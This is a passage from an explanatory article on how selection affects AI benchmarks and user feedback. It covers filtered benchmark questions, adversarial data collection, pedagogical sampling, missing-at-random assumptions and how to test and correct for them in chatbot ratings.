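Phan and colleagues responded by running their own checks. Experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall, and with about 18% in a subset on biology, chemistry and health. When one expert's objection was enough to count an answer as wrong, the 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts have to object.

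Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba later reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed the other 689 as uncertain. They were deliberately cautious, so some of the uncertain questions may be sound. The revisions raised the accuracy of eight models by 7–10 percentage points on average, and by 30–40 points on questions whose original problem or answer was wrong. Human experts made the final decisions, but models helped with the checking and suggested some of the repairs, which might have moved a few answer keys towards answers that models tend to give.

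None of these checks shows how many of the errors are due to the filter. Measuring that would require the error rate among the questions that the organizers rejected because models answered them correctly. The checks still affect how a score should be interpreted. If 18% of all keys were wrong, a model that solved 90% of the correctly keyed questions would fail 26% of the exam, and wrong keys would account for more than two-thirds of those failures.

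In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis replaced the original exam in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. The company's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists the original among its legacy evaluations (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

### Why the filter models score lower

Such a filter also biases comparisons against the models used to choose the questions. Suppose two models each solve 400 of 1,000 questions, with 250 solved by both. If an evaluator keeps only the 600 questions that the first model failed, the first model scores 0% on the new test, while the second solves 150 of the 600 and scores 25%.

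In practice, filter models score a little above zero because their answers vary between attempts. On HLE in 2025, GPT-4o scored about 3%, while o3-mini, which was not a filter model, scored about 13% on the text-only questions. However, o3-mini was also better at reasoning, so the gap doesn't show how much the filtering lowered GPT-4o's score.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) provide a cleaner comparison in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They trained BERT, an early language model, on 23,100 questions about Wikipedia passages, then paid crowd workers to write questions that it would get wrong. RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same 23,100 questions, scored 73.5% on ordinary questions, and BERT scored 73.3%. On the questions that had fooled BERT, RoBERTa scored 7.3%, while BERT scored 0% because the set included only questions it had got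 wrong. A version of BERT trained on half as much data scored 8.4% on that set, although it did worse than the original on ordinary questions.

The gap between BERT and RoBERTa nearly disappeared when the researchers randomly sampled what the same workers had written, whether or not it had fooled BERT. BERT then scored 29.6% and RoBERTa 28.6%.

Evaluators can look for weaknesses without keeping only the prompts that models fail. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. They chose prompts that were easy to explain, easy for people to solve, and surprising for a leading model to fail. The top five models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure that requires consistent success over repeated tries and closely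 related prompts.

### Training on questions that fooled a model

Many researchers hoped that training a model on its failures would make it rely less on superficial patterns. Kaushik and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning workers to three groups. One group wrote questions to fool the model BERT, another wrote questions to fool the model ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model involved. All three groups saw the same passages and earned a base pay of $0.75 for five questions. Workers trying to fool a model earned a $0.15 bonus for each success.

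For every passage on which someone had fooled BERT, the researchers counted the successful questions. They then built three training sets with that number of questions per passage, about 11,300 in total. The first contained the successful questions, the second a random choice from everything written to fool BERT, and the third a random choice from the ordinary questions. Here is how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on each:

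| Training questions | Test written to fool RoBERTa | DROP | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 21.9% | 34.1% | 60.0% | 37.0% |
| Written to fool BERT, chosen at random | 21.3% | 38.1% | 65.4% | 43.3% |
| Ordinary | 12.8% | 24.4% | 66.4% | 47.0% |

The first two tests are adversarial, meaning their writers tried to defeat a model. RoBERTa did much better on these tests when trained on questions written to fool BERT than when trained on ordinary questions, but worse on the other two. The pattern was similar across most of the study. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions instead of adversarial ones, by more than ten points on six of them.

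Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of selecting questions the model failed, because the same workers wrote both sets under the same incentive. Keeping only the questions that fooled the model barely raised the score on the test written to fool RoBERTa, and it lowered scores on the other three tests by four to six points.

One likely reason is that the filter changed the mix of questions. In test sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random adversarial ones and 50 of those that fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT was good at questions about dates, which discouraged workers from writing them. Wrong answer keys may also have contributed, though the study did not measure this. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and any errors they missed would have been concentrated in the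 set that fooled BERT.

Adding other data helped the random sample of adversarial questions more than it helped the questions that fooled BERT. When the researchers combined each set with the original 23,100 questions, RoBERTa scored 38.8% on TriviaQA with the questions that fooled BERT, 46.7% with the random adversarial ones and 48.0% with the ordinary ones. These models are very small by current standards and answered by copying words from a passage, so the effects may differ in size in modern chatbots. But the random assignment makes this unusually good evidence that adversarial collection itself caused the differences.

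### Examples drawn from a concept

An evaluator may instead choose examples to help a model learn. Suppose the evaluator has in mind a set of whole numbers from 1 to 100, either the even numbers or the multiples of ten. The model initially assigns equal probability to each, and the evaluator then gives it 30 as a member of the set. What should the model conclude?

Under weak sampling, somebody picks a number without regard to the set, for example by drawing at random from all 100, and the evaluator says whether it belongs. The chance of hearing "30 belongs" is then the same for both sets. This satisfies coarsening at random (CAR), so naive conditioning is correct and each set keeps a probability of 50%.

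Under strong sampling, the evaluator draws the example at random from the set. There are 50 even numbers and 10 multiples of ten, so the chance of drawing 30 is 1/50 if the set is the even numbers and 1/10 if it is the multiples of ten. The odds are now five to one in favour of multiples of ten, a probability of 83%.

In general, n independent draws from a set with h members have the likelihood

(1/h)^n

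if they all belong to the set, and zero otherwise. This is called the size principle, because it favours the smallest set that fits, more strongly with every example. If the evaluator draws 30, 80 and 10, the likelihood ratio is 5³, or 125 to one, and the probability of multiples of ten rises to 99.2%. Under weak sampling it would still be 50%, because all three numbers are also even.

Suppose an evaluator considers three sample replies good, and all three are bulleted lists. If the evaluator chose them from every kind of acceptable reply, the absence of ordinary paragraphs suggests that bullets matter. It doesn't suggest this if software supplied the three replies and the evaluator only approved each one.

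### Examples chosen by a teacher

A helpful teacher does better than draw at random. Someone teaching the even numbers would avoid 30, which also fits the multiples of ten, and pick a number like 38. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, turn this idea into a model called pedagogical sampling. It consists of two equations, with d for the example and h now standing for the concept:

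P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". In the first equation, teachers favour examples that would lead the learner to the right concept, and a larger α makes them more selective. The second equation is Bayes' rule for a learner who knows that teachers choose this way.

When α = 1, the calculation starts with a learner who conditions naively. Hearing 30 leaves this learner at 50% for each set, while hearing 38 proves that the set is the even numbers. A teacher of even numbers therefore gives a weight of 1 to each of the 40 even numbers that aren't multiples of ten, and a weight of 1/2 to each of the ten that are. The weights add up to 45, so this teacher picks 30 with probability 0.5/45, or 1/90. A teacher of multiples of ten has ten equally good options and picks 30 with probability 1/10. The odds are nine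 to one in favor of multiples of ten, so a learner who takes the teaching into account gives that set a probability of 90% after one example.

A teacher who knows the learner reasons this way has even less reason to use 30 as an example of the even numbers. If both keep adjusting to each other, the learner's probability rises from 90% to 98%, then to 99%, and approaches certainty. The learner gets more from the same example because it also learns from the examples the teacher avoided. The contestant in the Monty Hall puzzle gains in a similar way by thinking about which doors the host could have opened.

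People seem to teach and learn roughly like this. Shafto and colleagues' model fitted the results well in three experiments, with concepts defined by rules, by typical examples and by causes. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) studied a more realistic task, in which people taught regular expressions (patterns for matching text) by giving strings that did or did not match. Unlike random draws, the examples depended on one another and their order mattered. They came in clusters, which can make learning much easier. The paper also shows how to add reasoning about teachers to an existing learning algorithm.

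### When the learner misjudges the evaluator

This extra confidence is justified only if someone chose the example to teach the learner. If the number 30 was drawn at random and the evaluator only confirmed that it belonged, a learner that assumes a teacher chose it will be 90% confident when it should be 50% confident.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether it is worse to assume that someone is teaching when they are not, or to fail to notice that they are. In their terms, a literal human simply pursues an objective, and a literal robot assumes this when it interprets the human's behaviour. A pedagogic human acts to teach the literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the human is doing so.

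In one example, a robot watches a person take a walk and tries to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is forbidden, everyone uses the pavement. If it is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to use the grass or the pavement, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

Suppose the robot starts at 50% and sees someone use the pavement. The literal robot lowers the probability that grass is allowed to 1/3, and the pedagogic robot lowers it to zero. We can score each robot by the average squared difference between its probability and the truth (1 if grass is allowed, 0 if not):

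| Human | Robot | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 0 |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 0.06 |
| Literal | Literal | 0.17 |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 0.25 |

Failing to notice a teacher makes the robot too cautious. Imagining a teacher makes it certain of something that may be false.

Milli and Dragan prove that, on any task, each of the four pairs does at least as well as the next, as long as the human and the robot share the same measure of success. The pedagogic robot is the best partner for the pedagogic human, so the first pair does at least as well as the second. A pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal human would, so the second pair does at least as well as the third. The literal robot is the best partner for the literal human, so the third pair does at least as well as the fourth.

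The theorem still favours the pedagogic robot if people reliably teach. To see whether they do, Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid towards a goal. Each of the three tile colours was either safe or took away points, and the robot had to infer which colours were safe. Some participants earned points only for their own route, while others also earned points for how well another person did after watching them. The literal robot was more accurate with both groups, though its advantage with the people who were trying to teach was not statistically significant.

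Part of the explanation is that people who try to teach don't all do it the way the model assumes. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were only earning points for themselves, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0% of those asked to teach. In simulations where 70% of people taught and the rest behaved literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten points, to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

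A more accurate model of people may not help a robot infer their objectives. Milli and Dragan gave the pedagogic robot a mixture of the two models, which predicted people's behaviour much better, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They also construct a case with nine observations in which one model of the human makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as a rival model does. Yet Bayes' rule gives the nine true objectives a joint probability of 12.5% under the first model and 14.8% under the rival. The first model fits the behaviour better because it predicts how often people take an action that already reveals their objective, but the rival is better at interpreting the action that leaves the objective ambiguous. Developers who test a model of their evaluators only by how well it predicts feedback could therefore choose the one that is worse at inferring what the evaluators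 want.

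## Detecting selection that cannot be ignored

Developers would like to learn from their feedback whether they can ignore how people came to give it. Usually they can't. In the running example, flattering answers got 200 thumbs up and 150 thumbs down, and the other 4,650 users stayed silent. At least two explanations fit these numbers:

| | Rating depends on the verdict | Rating does not depend on the verdict |
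|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 2,000 (40%) | 2,857 (57%) |
| Chance of a rating if good | 10% | 7% |
| Chance of a rating if bad | 5% | 7% |
| Thumbs up | 200 | 200 |
| Thumbs down | 150 | 150 |
| Good answers among the unrated | 1,800 | 2,657 |

The left-hand explanation is true, but both explanations predict exactly the ratings the developers have. They differ only in what they predict for the users who gave no rating.

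### Why a good fit settles nothing

Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved in 1997 that, for any set of reports, some process that satisfies coarsening at random (CAR) fits perfectly, as long as the number of possible states is finite and the analyst places no restrictions on how common each state is. Jaeger restates their result, which has the slogan "car is everything".

The reviewer in the earlier example names one fault in each faulty answer and tosses a coin when both faults are present. This process violates CAR, but we can't detect the violation from the 250 reports of fault 1, 250 reports of fault 2 and 500 clean answers. The data would look the same if every faulty answer had both faults, and the reviewer would then satisfy CAR.

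*Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) shows how to construct the matching explanation. For simple counts like the chatbot's, the analyst divides the unlabelled cases in the same proportions as the labelled ones. Dividing the 4,650 silent users in the ratio 200 to 150 gives the 2,657 good answers in the right-hand column.

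Their general recipe, which needs a correction, instead fills in each missing label using the complete-data distribution of the analyst's original model. Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa (2026), in *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random*, explain that this produces labels that are missing at random (MAR) only if the original process meets an extra condition. In the running example, a model with 40% good answers would count 1,860 of the unrated answers as good, for a total of 2,060. Users would then have rated 9.7% of good answers and 5.1% of bad ones, so the labels would still be missing not at random (MNAR). The 1997 result still holds, because it allows the matching explanation to have a different share of good answers.

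The extra condition describes MNAR selection that does not bias overall estimates. Suppose a form has three yes-or-no questions, and people's answers are independent and equally often yes and no. A third of people answer everything, and the rest stop after one or two questions. Among those who stop early, people who would say yes to the third question are three times as likely to stop after two questions as after one, and the reverse holds for people who would say no. The two patterns cancel, so the data look exactly as if people had stopped at random, and naive conditioning gets the overall share of yes answers right. It is wrong only about particular groups, such as the people who stopped after two questions, 75% of whom would have said yes to the third. This cannot happen with a single label that is either present or missing, where the condition is the same as MAR.

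A survey taken before Slovenia's plebiscite on independence shows how model fit can mislead. It asked 2,074 people whether they supported independence and whether they would vote, and many answered "don't know" to at least one question. Staying home would count as voting no, so the aim was to estimate the share who would turn out and vote yes. Molenberghs and colleagues compared nine models of the missing answers. The simplest, which assumed the answers were missing completely at random (MCAR), fitted badly, while four that assumed they were missing not at random (MNAR) fitted perfectly.

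All four models have the same MAR counterpart, which also fits perfectly, so their fit is not evidence for MNAR over MAR. The counterpart puts the yes share at 89.2%, compared with an actual result of 88.5%. The simplest model's poor fit was evidence against that model, but not against MAR.

*Diagnosing missing always at random in multivariate data* (2017) notes that MCAR is easier to check. In the running example, users rated 7% of flattering answers and 3.2% of correcting ones, which rules out MCAR. This comparison shows that the type of answer affects how often users rate it, but it doesn't show whether the user's verdict does too.

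### Tests that rely on another assumption

Feedback can conflict with CAR once the analyst makes an additional assumption. For example, the developers of the fault form might believe that faults 1 and 2 occur independently. Since half of all answers are clean, independence would mean that some faulty answers have only one fault. That would rule out the CAR explanation, in which every faulty answer has both.

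The developers have rejected only the combination of CAR and independence. In the example they would be right to blame CAR, because the faults are nearly independent (10% of answers have both, and exact independence would give 9%). But if the faults always occurred together, the coin-tossing reviewer would produce the same 250, 250 and 500 reports. CAR would then be true, and the independence assumption would be false.

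*On Testing the Missing at Random Assumption* (Jaeger, 2006) turns this idea into a general test. The test compares the best fit that a restricted model can achieve under MAR with the best fit it can achieve when the selection process may be anything. The restriction could be, for example, the naive Bayes assumption that features are independent within each class. On synthetic data, the ratio of the two likelihoods was a good indicator of whether MAR held, provided the restriction was correct.

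Morikawa and colleagues propose another check of this kind, which fills the gaps using a fitted model of the complete data and then compares the filled-in data with the model's predictions. Even a definite model may not be enough to detect the selection, though. In their example with normally distributed data, a harmful MNAR process and an MCAR process produce identical observations.

Sometimes the form of the reports makes CAR testable. Suppose a developer wants to know when users lose patience during an hour-long session, and asks each user once whether it has happened yet. *On the Testability of the CAR Assumption* (Cator, 2004) analyses the medical version, in which a doctor sees each patient once and learns only whether a disease has begun. In both cases, CAR requires the time of the check to be independent of the time of onset. Because users who have lost patience don't regain it, the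 share saying yes cannot fall as the question comes later if CAR holds.

Cator also derives a numerical limit on the product of two shares. Let p be the share of users asked in the first half-hour and q the share who lose patience in that time. Under CAR, the share who are asked early and say yes is at most p × q, and the share who are asked late and say no is at most (1 − p) × (1 − q). Since p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) are each at most 1/4, the product of the two shares is at most 1/16, or 0.0625.

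Now suppose the software asks irritated users early. Half of all users are asked in the first half-hour, and 80% of them say yes. Of those asked later, 80% say no. The product is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so CAR is false. The test can never show that CAR is true, because a process that violates CAR can also produce shares of yes answers that rise with time. The test also depends on asking each user only once. If the developer could follow every user continuously until they left, CAR would be untestable again.

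Causal graphs, an approach that Karthika Mohan and Judea Pearl helped to develop for missing data, can also provide testable restrictions. The analyst draws a graph showing which variables directly influence others, including what causes each label to be missing. *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) points out that quantities in an MNAR model cannot be recovered without assumptions, and a graph makes those assumptions explicit. Leaving out an arrow from one variable to another assumes that the first does not directly influence the second, and some of these assumptions can be tested against the observed data.

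*On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) tests one such model. Suppose users can rate both the accuracy and the tone of an answer. The model lets their view of the tone influence whether they rate accuracy, and their view of the accuracy influence whether they rate tone. It also implies that, among users with the same two views, whether they leave one rating is independent of whether they leave the other. The test estimates the odds ratio between leaving one rating and leaving the other, which should be 1. But the model assumes that users' view of the accuracy has no effect on whether they rate accuracy, and with thumbs ratings that kind of effect is the main worry.

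### Comparing groups of users

Developers can sometimes learn about selection by comparing groups. Plass, Cattaneo and colleagues illustrate that CAR is untestable and contrast it with subgroup independence, an assumption that can be tested. In the running example, subgroup independence would mean that a user's chance of rating an answer depends on their verdict but not on the type of answer.

The ratings rule this out. Users gave a thumbs up to 4% of flattering answers and 1.2% of correcting ones. If satisfied users were equally likely to click for both types, and dissatisfied users were too, this gap would mean that correcting answers were good less often. They would then be bad more often and should have received more thumbs down, but they received fewer, 2% compared with 3%. The developers can therefore conclude that the type of answer affects clicking directly, but they still can't tell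 whether the verdict does.

If subgroup independence holds for some pair of groups, it makes MAR testable. Suppose two versions of the chatbot both flatter, and users don't know which one they have. The old version's answers are good 40% of the time and the new version's 60%. Users of either version rate 10% of good answers and 5% of bad ones, so they rate 7% of the old version's answers and 8% of the new version's. Under MAR these two rates would be equal, because subgroup independence lets the version affect rating only through the verdict, and under MAR the verdict has no effect.

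The developers can even recover the true figures. Let a be the chance of a rating for a good answer and b the chance for a bad one. Thumbs up divided by a, plus thumbs down divided by b, must account for all answers:

0.04/a + 0.03/b = 1 (old version)

0.06/a + 0.02/b = 1 (new version)

The only solution is a = 10% and b = 5%.

The chatbot version is the instrumental variable here. Breunig (2017), in *Testing Missing at Random using Instrumental Variables*, shows that MAR can be tested with a variable that, given the outcome, is unrelated to whether people respond. *Missing at Random or Not* (2020) applies the same idea by comparing two estimates, one valid under MAR and one that allows for MNAR but needs an instrument. It found strong evidence of MNAR in its application.

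The method depends on the instrument being valid. If the new version's answers were longer and fewer people reached the rating button, the rating rates would differ for a reason unrelated to the verdict. With two versions and two unknown chances, the equations will often have a plausible solution even when the instrument is invalid.

### Auditing a random sample

It is more reliable to collect labels from people who would otherwise have stayed silent. An audit sample consists of items drawn at random and labelled whether or not anyone volunteered feedback on them. Suppose the developers draw 200 answers of each type and get the user's verdict on every one. On average, 80 of the flattering answers and 120 of the correcting ones will be good, which is a lead of 20 points for correcting answers. The standard error of that gap is

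√(0.4 × 0.6/200 + 0.6 × 0.4/200) = 0.049

or about 5 points. A typical 95% confidence interval would therefore run from 10 to 30 points, while the volunteered ratings put correcting answers almost 20 points behind. Sampling error can't plausibly explain that difference, so the developers would know that their ratings were MNAR given the type of answer. They would learn this from 400 labels, whereas no number of volunteered ratings could have told them.

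Detecting a smaller bias takes a larger audit. If ratings overstated the quality of flattering answers by only 3 points, the developers would need to audit about 1,000 of those answers for the bias to be twice the audit's standard error.

Developers can also test for MNAR with a regression, as in *An integrated approach to test for missing not at random* (2022). It models the chance that a label is missing, using the other recorded variables and the label itself, and a likelihood-ratio test shows whether including the label improves the fit. This requires some information about the missing labels, which an audit provides. (The same audit can be used to estimate propensities for a correction.)

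An audit works only if nearly everyone responds. Suppose only 120 of the 200 users with flattering answers reply, and 48 of them call their answer good. That is 40% of those who replied, but the other 80 could all have said good or all bad, so the true share in the sample could be anywhere from 24% to 64%. Replacing the missing users with more cooperative ones would bring back the selection that the audit was meant to avoid.

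Who supplies the label also matters. If the label is the user's own verdict, a paid annotator's opinion of the same answer is a different label, and a gap between annotators and volunteers might reflect different tastes. Even the same user may answer differently when required to reply. Developers can check for this by comparing audit replies with ratings that the same users had already volunteered, as Yahoo's researchers did with songs. But only about 14 of the 200 audited users who received flattering answers would have volunteered a rating, so the check needs a much larger audit or a separate sample of raters.

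### Varying how strongly users are asked

Developers who can't get a reply from everyone can still randomize how they ask for ratings. Some users might see only the usual button, while others get a pop-up or a small payment for rating. Because users are assigned at random, the groups should have the same true share of good answers. If selection is ignorable under every request, the share of thumbs up for a given type of answer should also be the same across groups, even if more people rate in one group than in another.

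Here is what might happen with flattering answers, 40% of which are good:

| Request | Good answers rated | Bad answers rated | All answers rated | Thumbs up among ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 10% | 5% | 7% | 57% |
| Pop-up | 40% | 30% | 34% | 47% |
| Prominent button | 100% | 50% | 70% | 57% |

The developers would see only the last two columns. With 5,000 answers in each group, the drop from 57% to 47% is more than three times its standard error, so they could reject ignorability without knowing any user's unrecorded verdict. They still wouldn't know that the true share is 40%. The pop-up brings the estimate closer to it, but they couldn't tell from its ratings how much error remains.

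A stable share doesn't prove that selection is ignorable. A developer who compared only the ordinary button and the prominent one would see 57% both times and might wrongly trust that figure.

The comparison must be made separately for each type of answer. In the MAR version of the running example, the overall share of thumbs up is 46.3%, because users rate flattering answers more often. A pop-up that made them rate both types equally often would raise that share to 50%, even though selection was already ignorable within each type.

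Randomizing also requires that the request itself not affect the rating. An annoying pop-up could make people think less of the answer they have just read, which would lower the share of thumbs up. One safeguard is to show the pop-up only after the user has finished reading, but this helps only if the irritation doesn't carry over into the rating.

### Bounds without assumptions

Developers who have only the volunteered ratings can still work out what is possible. At one extreme, every silent user who got a flattering answer thought it was bad, and only the 200 thumbs up count. At the other, they all thought it was good. The same calculation works for correcting answers:

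| Type of answer | Lowest possible share of good answers | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 4% (200 of 5,000) | 97% (4,850 of 5,000) |
| Correcting | 1.2% (60 of 5,000) | 98% (4,900 of 5,000) |

These bounds are correct whatever the selection process, but they can't show which type is better. The distance between them equals the share of answers without a rating, so persuading more people to rate narrows them, but collecting more answers at the same rating rate doesn't. The pop-up's ratings would put the share of flattering answers that are good between 16% and 82%, and the prominent button's ratings would put it between 40% and 70%.

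Every share θ between 4% and 97% fits the ratings equally well, because chances of a rating of a = 0.04/θ and b = 0.03/(1 − θ) reproduce the observed counts exactly. Jaeger makes the same point about partial observations in general. If the analyst assumes nothing about the selection process, the set of possible answers is usually too large to be useful, so assuming CAR narrows that set as well as simplifying the calculation.

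A restricted model of the complete data can help here as well. Jaeger (2012), in *The AI&M Procedure for Learning from Incomplete Data*, fits such models while allowing for every possible selection process. This approach was feasible in experiments with Bayesian networks, which describe how variables depend on one another. Jaeger concludes that considering every way of filling in the missing data is "unnecessarily weak". But the ordinary EM algorithm, which ignores selection, was also quite effective on data that were not missing at random (MAR).

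Bounds are more useful when fewer labels are missing. For the Slovenian survey, Molenberghs and colleagues report that the yes share is 69% if everyone whose vote is uncertain is counted as a no, and 90% if they are all counted as yeses. Even the lower figure is enough to predict that independence would win. The bounds also reveal an error in the simplest analysis, which used only people who had answered both questions and estimated 93%, a figure that no way of filling in the missing answers could produce. That analysis had dropped 86 people who answered only one question but said no to it, which was enough to count them as noes.

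### Sensitivity analysis

Between trusting the ratings and assuming nothing, developers can ask how strong selection would have to be to change their conclusion. Dividing the observed odds by an assumed selection ratio (here, a good answer's chance of a rating divided by a bad one's) gives the true odds under that assumption. The observed odds are 200/150 for flattering answers and 60/100 for correcting ones, with these results:

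| Assumed selection ratio | Good flattering answers | Good correcting answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 77% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 55% |
| 1 | 57% | 38% |
| 2 | 40% | 23% |
| 4 | 25% | 13% |

Flattering answers rank higher in every row of the table because the size of the ratio doesn't affect the ranking when it is the same for both types. The ranking reverses only if the ratio for flattering answers is more than 2.22 times the ratio for correcting ones, where 2.22 is the observed odds for flattering answers divided by those for correcting ones. In the running example the true ratios are 2 and 0.4, which differ by a factor of 5, so the ranking does reverse. Because the ratios differ, the correct figures of 40% and 60% are in different rows.

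Developers can then investigate what range the two ratios are likely to fall in. If they had good reason to think that both were between 0.7 and 1.4, the ratios could differ by a factor of at most 2, and flattering answers would keep their lead. If they could say only that both were between 0.5 and 2, the ratios could differ by a factor of up to 4, and the ranking would be uncertain. The arithmetic can't determine which range is reasonable, but an audit of a similar product might, as might evidence that people welcome praise more than correction and are more likely to click when they welcome an answer.

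Comparing several models is a looser kind of sensitivity analysis. The nine models of the Slovenian survey gave yes shares from 74% to 89%, and an earlier MNAR analysis had given 78%. The actual share, 88.5%, was within the range of the nine models, but the true value can fall outside such a range, which depends on the models the analysts tried. Molenberghs and colleagues suggest including MAR counterparts in the comparison, and treat the plebiscite as evidence that MAR is a sensible main assumption. But this is one case, and it concerns voters who were asked directly. Chatbot users who choose whether to click may behave quite differently.

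### Updating for the worst case

Sometimes a learner must act on a single report without knowing how the evaluator chose it. *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) treats this as a game. The learner knows how common each state is. An imaginary opponent chooses among the true reports to make the learner's predictions as bad as possible, and the learner picks the probabilities that do best against this opponent.

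The earlier version of the Monty Hall puzzle has three equally likely answers and an evaluator who never rejects the model's answer A. After the report "B is wrong", the worst-case method gives A a probability of 1/3 and C a probability of 2/3. This is the usual solution, but the method reaches it without assuming that the evaluator tosses a coin when A is correct.

To see what the learner gains, suppose it pays a penalty of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer. If it always gives A 1/3 and the remaining alternative 2/3, its average penalty is

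1/3 × −log(1/3) + 2/3 × −log(2/3) = 0.64

whatever the evaluator does when A is correct. Naive conditioning, which gives each of them 1/2, always costs 0.69. A learner who knew that the evaluator rejected B whenever possible could get the average down to 0.46. But if it assumed this and was wrong, it would sometimes give the correct answer a probability of zero, and the penalty would be infinite.

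With this kind of penalty, the solution follows a rule that van Ommen and colleagues call reverse CAR. The rule gives a state the same probability after every report that fits it, provided that the opponent uses those reports, whereas CAR gives a report the same probability in every state that fits it. A therefore gets 1/3 after either rejection. For the reviewer who names one fault, reverse CAR gives a 20% chance that an answer has both, whichever one the reviewer named. This matches the result for a reviewer who tosses a coin, while naive conditioning gives 33%.

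The right probabilities can depend on the penalty. Van Ommen and colleagues find that logarithmic and squared penalties lead to different answers for some games very similar to Monty Hall. But in Monty Hall itself and a wider class of games, the reverse CAR solution is optimal for any penalty that treats the possible states alike. Van Ommen and colleagues concede that people who send messages rarely try to be as uninformative as possible. The method is still useful because it limits the expected penalty even when the evaluator has no such aim.

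The best strategy for the worst case depends on when the imaginary opponent makes its choice. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, give an example that we can apply to a chatbot. Two-thirds of the chatbot's answers are good, and some carry a flag whose connection with quality is unknown. A learner who plans ahead for the worst case will ignore the flag and always predict "good", which is wrong a third of the time. A learner who considers every possible connection only after seeing whether there is a flag can no longer rule out any probability that the answer is good, so its worst-case choice is to toss a coin.

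A learner who waits for the report before planning for the worst case would also get Monty Hall wrong. After hearing "B is wrong", a learner who considers every possible habit of the evaluator finds that the probability of A could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Under the logarithmic penalty, the worst case is 1/2, so this learner gives the same answer as naive conditioning. Planning ahead makes more sense if the evaluator's habits were settled before the report, as they normally are.

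Worst-case updating can't replace an audit, because it requires known starting probabilities, and the chatbot's developers don't know how common good answers are. If an audit found that 40% of flattering answers are good, the method would give each unrated flattering answer a 40% chance of being good, because an opponent trying to reveal as little as possible would never give a rating. In the running example, the true figure for unrated answers is 38.7%.

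## Correcting for selection

Developers could correct their ratings for selection if they knew how the chance that a user rates a response depends on what they think of it. Ordinary logs don't contain that information, so every correction has to get it from elsewhere, such as an assumption, randomised requests for ratings or a small set of extra labels.

### Weighting ratings by their propensity

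Inverse-propensity weighting gives each rating a weight of one divided by its propensity. If there are n answers, and answer i has label Lᵢ and propensity πᵢ, the estimated share of good answers is

(1/n) × sum over rated answers of Lᵢ/πᵢ

An answer with a 5% chance of being rated enters this sum one time in twenty, with a weight of 20 when it does, so on average it counts once. To train a reward model this way, developers divide the loss on each rating by πᵢ.

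Which biases the weights can fix depends on what the propensities take into account. In the MAR version of the running example, the propensity depended only on the type of answer, and weights of 1/0.07 and 1/0.032 restored the true overall approval share of 50%. Such weights change how much each type counts, but not the mix of thumbs up and thumbs down within a type. A reward model that can recognise flattery therefore learns the same rewards with or without them. The weights do help a misspecified model that has to give both types the same score, which would learn 46.3% approval without them and 50% with them.

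In the original MNAR version, a thumbs up and a thumbs down on the same type of answer need different weights. Dividing each count by the true chance that such a rating is given turns the 200 thumbs up for flattering answers into 200/0.10 = 2,000 and the 150 thumbs down into 150/0.05 = 3,000, which gives the correct 40% share of thumbs up. For correcting answers, the same calculation gives 3,000 and 2,000, or 60%. For a flexible reward model, this weighting is equivalent to subtracting the log of the selection ratio from the learned log-odds. But a developer who estimates the chance of a rating from recorded features will find only the averages, 7% for flattering answers and 3.2% for correcting ones, and weights based on those averages don't change the errors within each type.

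### A precedent from recommender systems

A small random sample can supply the missing propensities. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, used one to correct Yahoo's song ratings, with Bayes' rule in this form:

P(rated | verdict) = P(verdict | rated) × P(rated) / P(verdict)

The volunteered ratings provide the two quantities in the numerator, and the random sample provides the denominator. If an audit found that 40% of flattering answers are good, the chance that a good one gets rated would be 0.571 × 0.07/0.40, or 10%.

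The random sample was about 2,700 ratings, 5% of those Yahoo had collected for randomly chosen songs. The researchers used the resulting weights to train on more than 300,000 volunteered ratings, then tested the predictions on the other random ratings. Weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. An existing method that modelled the ratings and the selection process jointly had an error of 2.18, which is worse than no correction.

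They also had 290 crowd workers shop for a coat in a simulated online store and rate some of the coats. This time they estimated propensities from features such as the shopper's age and the type of coat, without a random sample. The error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09, but the two datasets differ in too many ways to show that the lack of a random sample caused the smaller drop.

Weighting matters for evaluation too. In a simulation with film ratings, Schnabel and colleagues compared two sets of predictions. Both wrongly gave five stars to the same number of films, but those films deserved one star in the first set and four in the second. The average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. Because users seldom rated films they disliked, the errors estimated from the unweighted ratings were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look better. Weighting by the known propensities recovered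 the true errors.

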